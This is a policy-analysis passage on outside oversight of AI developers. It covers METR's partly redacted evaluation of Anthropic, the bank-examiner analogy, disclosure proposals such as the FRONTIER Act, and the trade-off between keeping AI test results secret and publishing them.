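Readers can't fully check METR's estimate either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers speed up their own research. METR was able to publish its conclusion and disclose that evidence was missing, which is much better than publishing nothing. But the public now has to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

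Anthropic compares the METR staff to bank examiners, who work inside large banks. Examiners have legal powers and a bank can't ask them to leave, whereas no law requires Anthropic to keep METR. But METR has more freedom to speak than examiners, whose reports are normally confidential.

The October plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation would require companies to regularly tell the government how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. The plan is a proposal to policymakers and not yet law. METR's finding suggests that someone would need to check the disclosures.

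### Secrecy and publication

Officials have strong reasons to keep some test results secret. Published attack methods help attackers, published test questions soon become useless, and weapons scientists could not contribute without secrecy. Companies would also share less if they thought officials might publish their trade secrets, so making the reports public could make the tests worse.

The case for publication is that outsiders have little reason to believe a result they cannot examine. A hospital deciding whether to use a model needs to know what the testers looked for. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen groups from both left and right joined September's request for the framework's text. Secrecy also hides incompetence and favouritism as effectively as it hides attack methods. If officials passed a weak model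 from a friendly company, only the officials and the company might know.

Much of what the two sides want concerns different information, so officials can keep attack methods and test questions secret and still publish which version they tested, how long they had, which risks they covered and what they concluded. If a result exposes a software flaw, they can wait to publish it until suppliers have released a fix. Security researchers commonly allow 90 days for this.

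Redactions are hard to check because whoever removes a passage may claim it is dangerous when it is only embarrassing. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish their audit reports but let them redact trade secrets and security details if they justified what they removed. Licensed verifiers would see the unredacted material, so at least one outsider could judge whether a redaction was honest. METR's readers have no such verifier, and neither does anyone outside the government who wants to know how the NSA chose its threshold.
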